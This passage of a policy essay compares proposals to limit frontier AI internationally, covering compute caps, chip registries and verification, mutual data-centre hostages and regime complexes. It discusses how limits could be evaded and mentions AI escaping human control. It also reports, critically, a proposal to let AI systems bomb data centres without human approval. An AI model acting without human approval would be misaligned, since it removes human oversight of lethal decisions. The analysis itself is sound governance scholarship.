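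Countries outside the treaty are a problem for both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members have some leverage through the chip supply, provided that Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, cooperates. Taiwan cannot easily join a treaty with China, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and MIRI suggests doing the same for AI.

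### Better algorithms weaken the limits

On past trends, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The next table shows how this would affect MIRI's limits if nothing slowed the decline.

| Years from now | Operations that match a 10²⁴ run today | Largest unmonitored cluster for the same protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 H100s |
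| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 of an H100 |

After a little over four years, a training run that nobody had to report could match one at today's upper limit. If algorithms improved twice as fast, which is at the low end of Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, this would take about two years. Inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

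Kaplan's December essay makes this worry harder to dismiss, since he writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. MIRI's draft is also more than a year old. If algorithms have kept improving at their past rate, a training run at the draft's upper limit would now produce a model that needed about three times as much compute when Scher and colleagues set the limit.

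The treaty's technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but only for thirty days without the council's approval. The United States or China could then block the change. Requiring both countries' votes is a good way to stop either from loosening the treaty alone, but this treaty would need tightening almost every year. A schedule of automatic reductions, which the council could stop only if both countries agreed, would work better.

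Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the ban on research to slow the erosion. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor the relevant people. Scher and colleagues also assume that few people can do this work, which was more reassuring in 2025, before METR estimated that AI might account for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Interviews with scientists reveal less when models do much of the research. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments must control how people use models as well as how they train them. That would require more invasive inspections than their draft provides.

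The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite approach. Companies would publish their algorithms, and governments would decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Publication would let outsiders spot reckless work, but it would also give every new method to anyone hiding chips. One commenter on the project's announcement would rather restrict advanced knowledge to vetted researchers, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know the most efficient methods, and either could use them in secret.

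The erosion could be slower than the table suggests for two reasons. First, researchers need a lot of compute to test new ideas, so a cap on compute would also slow the search for better algorithms. Second, many improvements seem to help mainly in large training runs. One commenter estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, small hidden clusters would gain much less than the past trend implies. A cap would probably still add years of delay, but a government could not count on decades without knowing how well the limits on research were working.

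### Who gains from the deal?

Even perfect inspections would not settle how to divide the benefits. Friedman argues that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still find no terms that both would accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. A deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. MIRI's draft has the same difficulty and lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

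Alexander answers that China is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. He also expects AI to create so much wealth that everyone could be satisfied. More wealth would help with a dispute over money, but it would help less with a dispute over military power, where one country's gain is the other's loss.

A blog post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China sees itself as losing. China leads the United States in areas including electricity, batteries and industrial robots, and the American lead in AI models is perhaps eight months. A member of the Plan A team replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is probably true, but it means only that one of the two countries will usually want an agreement, and a treaty needs both to want one at the same time.

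The project also expects Chinese leaders to take superintelligence more seriously as the evidence mounts. Friedman thinks they could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to better AI that foreigners inspect.

Plan A also gives the two governments no procedure for settling disputes after they sign. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The American president phones Xi Jinping, and "they yell at each other." Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The blog post objects that governments would be unlikely to give a rival such power over their economies without first knowing how they would resolve these disputes.

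The team replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, and that inspections and hostages would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise the rest. MIRI's draft has a clearer rule. The council changes nothing without consensus, so a disputed method would stay off the approved list. The rule would have settled the argument in the scenario without a phone call, but it would also let either country block a harmless method for commercial reasons.

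### Would anyone destroy the hostages?

A hostage deters cheating only if the cheater expects to lose it. In the earlier example of shifting power, a hostage worth 0.1 to the rising state was enough to keep the peace. If that state thinks its rival is only 25% likely to act, the hostage must be worth 0.4. Under Plan A, destruction is mutual, so bigger hostages also give the rival more to lose by acting.

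Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that a country would destroy a treaty violator's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. The fear of retaliation that usefully stops countries from using nuclear weapons would here stop China from punishing the violation. By the late 2030s, the assets at risk would include chip factories and robots as well as data centres, and so most of the physical economy.

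China's threat is even weaker given each side's share of compute and protected reserves. Under the plan for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Each country also keeps a reserve that its rival cannot destroy, in line with what it owned before the deal, and the American reserve is ten times the size of China's. Destroying all compute outside the reserves would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one.

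This also gives the United States a reason to start the destruction itself, perhaps on the pretext that China had cheated. A comment in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes the reverse case, in which China's economy depends less on AI chips, so China gains from crippling everyone's. Friedman objects more generally that vulnerable data centres give a rival a reason to attack or seize them first, and could make a false alarm disastrous. Putting them in third countries would save lives but would not remove these incentives, and Canada and Mongolia might refuse to host them.

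The later a treaty collapses, the less time there would be to respond. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's figures, in which the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and every tenfold increase makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. If the treaty's collapse in 2030 would lead to superintelligence in a year, a collapse in 2033 would do so in about two weeks, and one in 2040 in less than a day. Inspectors who took several days to confirm a violation would be too late. The violator might also have time to copy its models elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed.

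One of Forethought's suggested remedies is to let AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more credible because nobody would have to decide to carry it out. But a false alarm would immediately trigger an attack. The remedy also conflicts with the principle Trump and Xi reportedly accepted in November, that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI.

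Forethought would prefer to reverse the plan, at least at first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal failed, much less compute would then be available for a race. Governments could also change their minds later, since it is easier to start building data centres than to destroy them. But algorithms leak more easily than chips, and the resulting AI might be harder to understand than a larger model that reasons in plain language. A contributor to the scenario, commenting on the announcement, thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute alone could, in many cases, gain 15 to 30 years.

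The case for starting with a limit on chips seems stronger, mainly because such a limit does not depend on a threat that governments may be unwilling to carry out. But a limit that leaves existing chips in place, as MIRI's draft does, would not give other countries much time to react if one broke out of the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out quickly with the chips it already had, whereas rebuilding the industry from nothing might take a decade or more.

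### What would people give up?

A halt would delay any discoveries that better AI might have made, including medicines, and would be expensive for the industry and for investors. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks. Their proposal would let people keep using current models and would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

How much people would lose from a freeze depends on how far existing AI can still spread. Kokotajlo's team thinks that today's models alone would transform society over twenty years about as much as the internet did. If so, a freeze would give up the largest gains but keep many of the nearer ones. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that a very long halt would also leave the world to face pandemics and the threat of nuclear war without the help that better AI might provide. At some point, those risks could outweigh the danger from AI.

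Plan A is meant to avoid most of this loss. In its scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seriously doubts this could happen. The plan could still be worthwhile with much lower growth, but the promise of enormous wealth is supposed to attract both countries to the bargain.

### Who could abuse these powers?

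Inspectors who monitor AI chips may also be able to see what people use them for. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would let governments monitor AI traffic in readable form, and only 100,000 H100s or their equivalent, worldwide, could serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody keeps their conversations. The scenario projects 60 billion H100 equivalents by 2034. If companies, engineers and politicians do most of their work with AI by then, a government with access to that traffic could watch most of that work.

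The Plan A team replied that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse in the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries have advanced AI and the public knows less about it. Another commenter was not persuaded, because the governments carrying out any plan that protects the public can choose a version that keeps the controls and drops the protections. Plan A's promise of privacy has no backing comparable to the threat of destruction that enforces its limits on AI.

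Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison. Without a treaty, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the first superintelligence, if anyone can control it. They note that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and they would keep the new powers narrow. Inspectors could begin with a register of large chip clusters, which seems much less intrusive than access to everyone's conversations. The limits on research are more worrying, because a government could use a list of forbidden topics against scientists it disliked.

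Other countries would have their own reasons to object. Under MIRI's draft, an Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to the treaty's staff and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, whose countries' companies might be its competitors. The draft also assumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. This prevents developers from avoiding the rules by claiming other intentions, but it could also let the two most powerful members use a minor breach by a weaker country as grounds for disrupting its AI industry.

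## Can several partial institutions do together what none does alone?

Both treaties begin with a bargain between the United States and China, which the two countries then extend to everyone else. Governments have usually tackled large problems in a more piecemeal way. Climate policy, for example, involves a UN convention, a scientific panel, the World Bank, the G20 and many deals between pairs of countries. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single authority above them.

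In principle, a regime complex could close a gap that each of its institutions leaves open, because different institutions could supply the mandate, instrument, members and speed that a cooperation problem requires. A UN panel might include all the right countries, a regulator might have the power to fine companies, and a hotline might be fast enough for an emergency. But the panel's warning won't restrain anyone unless the regulator acts on it, so whether the gap closes depends largely on how the institutions are connected.

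### Why governments build this way

*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) gives three reasons why climate policy took this form. Climate change is many problems, such as cutting emissions and paying poor countries to adapt, and they need different tools. States with similar interests form clubs and see little reason to give them up for something broader. Countries also become interested at different times, and the early ones resist changing what they have already built. AI policy has developed similarly. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022, the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the UN's scientific panel first met in 2026.

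Keohane and Victor accept that an ideal comprehensive treaty would be better than the regime complex, but they find that the regime complex has two advantages over treaties that governments would actually sign. Different groups of states can adopt different rules, and they can change one part without renegotiating the rest. A single institution can be hard to change. The UN climate convention went for years without formal voting rules because adopting them required unanimity and oil exporters refused. Kazakhstan spent more than a decade trying to join the countries with emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol so that it could trade carbon credits, but the procedure kept it out.

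*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) applies similar reasoning to AI. Small groups can move faster. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while the 125 parties to the talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Separate agreements may also let a reluctant major power accept one part of a package it would reject as a whole. When negotiators put everything into one agreement, they may have to weaken it for everyone, as they did with the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

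The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows how institutions in a regime complex can both help and hinder each other. According to studies that Keohane and Victor cite, it has done much more than the Kyoto Protocol to reduce warming gases, although that was not its purpose. But Cihon and colleagues point out that it encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost thirty years to correct the problem.

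Without a central authority, a government can also forum shop, taking an issue to whichever institution is likely to give it the answer it wants. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most cases of successful forum shopping. Poorer states struggle to send staff to every meeting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Klein and Patrick, adds that rivals such as the United States and China may set up competing institutions, and that it becomes harder to hold any government to account.

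For dangerous AI, the most serious weakness is that nobody has to act. Suppose the UN panel warned that a new kind of model was likely to escape human control. Everyone could truthfully give a reason for not acting: the panel could say that it only assesses evidence, the standards bodies could say that they only write standards, and each government could say that it was waiting for the others.

### What exists at the end of 2026

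| Institution or rule | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Experts from every region | Assess evidence for all UN members |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | Hold discussions |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU agreed in 2024 to form it, including the United States but not China | Share test methods and run joint tests |
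| Council of Europe convention on AI | Countries inside and outside Europe can join; the United States signed in 2024 but had not ratified it | Commit its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used |
| EU AI Act | EU members, and foreign companies that sell AI there | Fine companies, and require safety tests and incident reports for the largest models |
| Chip export controls | The United States, with Japan and the Netherlands | Deny advanced chips and chipmaking machines to other countries |
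| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it in 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai | Promote cooperation and access to AI |

The UN panel is the closest thing to the Commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. It has worked quickly, first meeting on 3 March 2026 and releasing a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security and children. The panel also said that if an institution waits for scientific consensus, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

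The speed of the UN's AI panel is encouraging because a critic cited by the Institute for Law & AI thought AI was not ready for such a body, noting that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international assessments. The AI panel's authority is less certain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such panels lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

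The Global Dialogue first met the following week, for two days in Geneva. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes it as a meeting about how to regulate a technology that is changing faster than its rules. Even these two UN bodies do not automatically work together. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) was still suggesting that the Dialogue's new co-chairs could use the panel's findings to plan the next meeting.

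Only the EU's law and the chip controls put direct pressure on a developer, and neither was designed to carry out the panel's advice. The EU's law exempts AI that a company builds only for military use. Governments use the chip controls to serve their own foreign policy and can loosen them in a trade deal.

Cihon and colleagues suggested judging whether a patchwork like this is good enough by asking whether its rules conflict, whether its institutions coordinate, and whether it fills gaps by itself. Conflict has been limited so far, partly because many of the institutions impose no rules that could conflict. The clearest tension is between spreading the benefits of AI and keeping chips from rivals. The safety institutes provide some coordination.

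The third question has the least encouraging answer, because even together these partial institutions cannot limit how fast anyone develops frontier AI. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues listed AI-enabled cyberwarfare and AI that outperforms people at every task among the problems that international law did not clearly cover. Since then, governments have added the panel, the Dialogue and an American-Chinese channel for AI incidents, and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would increase disclosure.

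### Four institutions designed to fit together

Belfield designed a set of institutions in which a finding by one would trigger action by another. The institutions would use access to advanced chips as their main incentive.

1. Each country would license its own frontier developers. A company would notify its government before a very large training run, initially one above 10²⁶ operations. Later it might need approval, based on evidence that the run was acceptably safe.
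2. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries applied them. Unlike a body that certified only governments' rules, it could also monitor companies and data centres directly.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Belfield takes this from Article III of the NPT, which ties exports of nuclear material to IAEA safeguards.
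4. The United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier AI together. Belfield compares this project to the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped to pay for, with the largest contributors getting more of the technology and contracts. It would gradually absorb the remaining private projects.

Suppose a country that imports its chips secretly lets a local company train a frontier model. The system would have several chances to notice.

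A registry would record where each advanced chip was sold. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Auditors could check that a chip was still where its owner said by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which would take longer if someone had moved the chip to another continent.

Chips could also be used for an undeclared training run without being moved. To check for this, auditors could send computing puzzles to chips chosen at random. A chip that failed to return a solution in time might be busy with such a run, and auditors could learn this without seeing the work itself. Inspectors could also visit to look for chips that were missing or had been tampered with, and they would need to check only a sample. If a country had diverted one in every hundred of its registered chips, inspectors who looked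 for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Once the agency found the country non-compliant, the other members would stop selling it advanced chips until it complied. It would keep the chips it had, although Belfield suggests that future chips might need regular signed permission to keep working at full speed. He expects the loss of new chips to hurt because old ones fall behind within years or even months. Other suppliers would be hard to find because many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies. By comparison, export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

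This design fixes the main weakness of a loose regime complex because it sets in advance who must respond to a violation and how. It would probably work well on a wealthy importer without chip factories. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries that might resent the rules.

It would work less well against a country in a hurry, which could finish its secret model before it needed the next generation of chips. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will need ever more compute, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent models suggests that this has already happened to some extent.

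The agency would also take time to build. Belfield expects the whole system to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA agreed on its inspection model only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened.

### What if the violator is the United States or China?

Belfield expects the agency to begin without China. He cites hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the allied project.

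The threat to withhold chips is weaker against a country that already cannot buy many of the best ones. Belfield answers that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. That would be a real reward, but China would have to open its data centres to an agency made up of American allies. It would have less reason to accept this if it could get some of the chips by bargaining directly with Washington, as it has with Nvidia's H200.

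A Chinese refusal could also weaken the agreement elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that countries seeking civilian nuclear technology had to accept strict conditions because the United States and the Soviet Union both restricted the supply, leaving them no other supplier. If China offered AI with fewer conditions, some countries would take it to avoid foreign inspectors, even though the models might be worse.

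The difficulty with the United States is finding someone to impose the penalty. If the agency found that an American company had broken the rules with its government's help, the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan could withhold chips. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China.

In discussing the allied project, Belfield considers a similar threat: if Washington tried to exclude its allies, they might keep their chips, researchers and energy for a project of their own. He thinks this gives them some leverage, but he calls it very much a second-best option and doubts that they could replace American protection. Punishing the United States would be harder still, because slowing the American project would help the country that several of these allies fear most.

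Belfield's system could therefore control most countries, and it could control American companies if the US government enforced the rules. It could not restrain either leading state against its will.

### Which functions can states assemble from parts?

A useful test is to ask what each function would still be worth if the United States or China stayed out.

| Function | What remains if one of them stays out | Can states assemble it? |
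|---|---|---|
| Information | Other governments still learn about the risks | Yes |
| Standards | Other regulators and companies still benefit from common tests | Yes |
| Notification | Members still warn each other, but may hear nothing about the absent country's accidents | Mostly, if a separate channel covers that country |
| Certification | It still influences countries that need the members' chips or customers | Yes, for those countries |
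| Limits on pace | Countries that hold back may fall behind the one that does not | Not without both leading states |
| Joint action in a crisis | Members can shut down their own copies of a dangerous model, but others may keep running | Only in part |

The first four functions gain value as more countries join, but they are useful from the start. Different institutions can also provide them. The safety institutes could write a test, the EU could require it by law, and the UN could help poorer countries use it. The Institute for Law & AI describes an approach that would rely on existing organisations in this way, for example by giving the G20 a committee to coordinate AI policy.

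A limit on the pace of AI development, by contrast, needs both leading states, because no number of smaller members can replace either one. Governments can prepare much of their response to a crisis separately, such as the legal power to stop a model, but they still have to use that power at about the same time.

These last two functions may not need a single binding treaty. Keohane and Victor recommend small steps, with each state taking its next step only after its partner has taken one. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons about a week apart, without a treaty or inspections. The United States and China might similarly each delay one large training run and see what the other does.

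The 1991 example is only moderately encouraging. The Cold War was ending, Gorbachev's government was about to collapse, and both leaders had their own reasons to bring these weapons home. A delayed training run is also easier to fake or reverse than a withdrawal of weapons. Still, the two leaders' decision was the essential part, whatever its legal form. Shared tests and a register of chips could make such a decision less risky by helping each side see whether the other had stopped.

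### Where have regime complexes produced restraint?

Climate policy is the textbook case of a regime complex, and its results are discouraging. Keohane and Victor (2011) see "little reason for optimism" that the regime complex will reduce emissions fast enough to meet widely discussed goals, such as limiting warming to two degrees. They still think it is better than any comprehensive treaty that governments would accept.

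Ozone protection succeeded, but it had a binding treaty at its centre. The Montreal Protocol set limits on production and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Keohane and Victor attribute its success mainly to new technology, which regulation had encouraged. Substitutes for the banned chemicals turned out to be cheap, often cheaper than the originals, so countries gave up little by complying.

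Frontier AI has no such substitute yet. A company that could make the same profits from a safer design would switch, but a government that wants a military lead may want the most powerful system available. Research on safer designs could produce a substitute, which is a good reason to fund the Safety Project. The ozone case suggests regulation may have to come first, because companies had little reason to look for substitutes until governments began to restrict ozone-depleting chemicals.

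Keohane and Victor describe other ways to discourage countries from leaving the effort to others. One is to exclude them from something valuable. After a 1973 convention on pollution from ships, compliance rose sharply because countries could keep polluting ships out of major ports. Belfield's chip agreement uses the same method. Another way is for a small group of countries to watch each other and retaliate, as the few that hunted fur seals in the North Pacific did. An agreement between the United States and China to limit the pace of AI development would have to work this way, since neither can easily exclude the other.

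Nuclear non-proliferation is the closest match to Belfield's design. The IAEA inspects, the NPT creates the obligation, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, controls exports. Governments created these parts over almost twenty years, and together they helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states far below what many had feared in the 1960s.

But the suppliers have made an exception for an important country. They formed their group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008, the United States persuaded them to let India buy nuclear fuel and technology, although India had never joined the NPT. An AI agency's certificates could be bypassed in the same way if the United States wanted an exception for a friendly country.

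The system also did little to restrain the two countries that led it. The world had about 40,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, and about 70,000 in 1986. The total fell substantially only after the United States and the Soviet Union began making cuts together.
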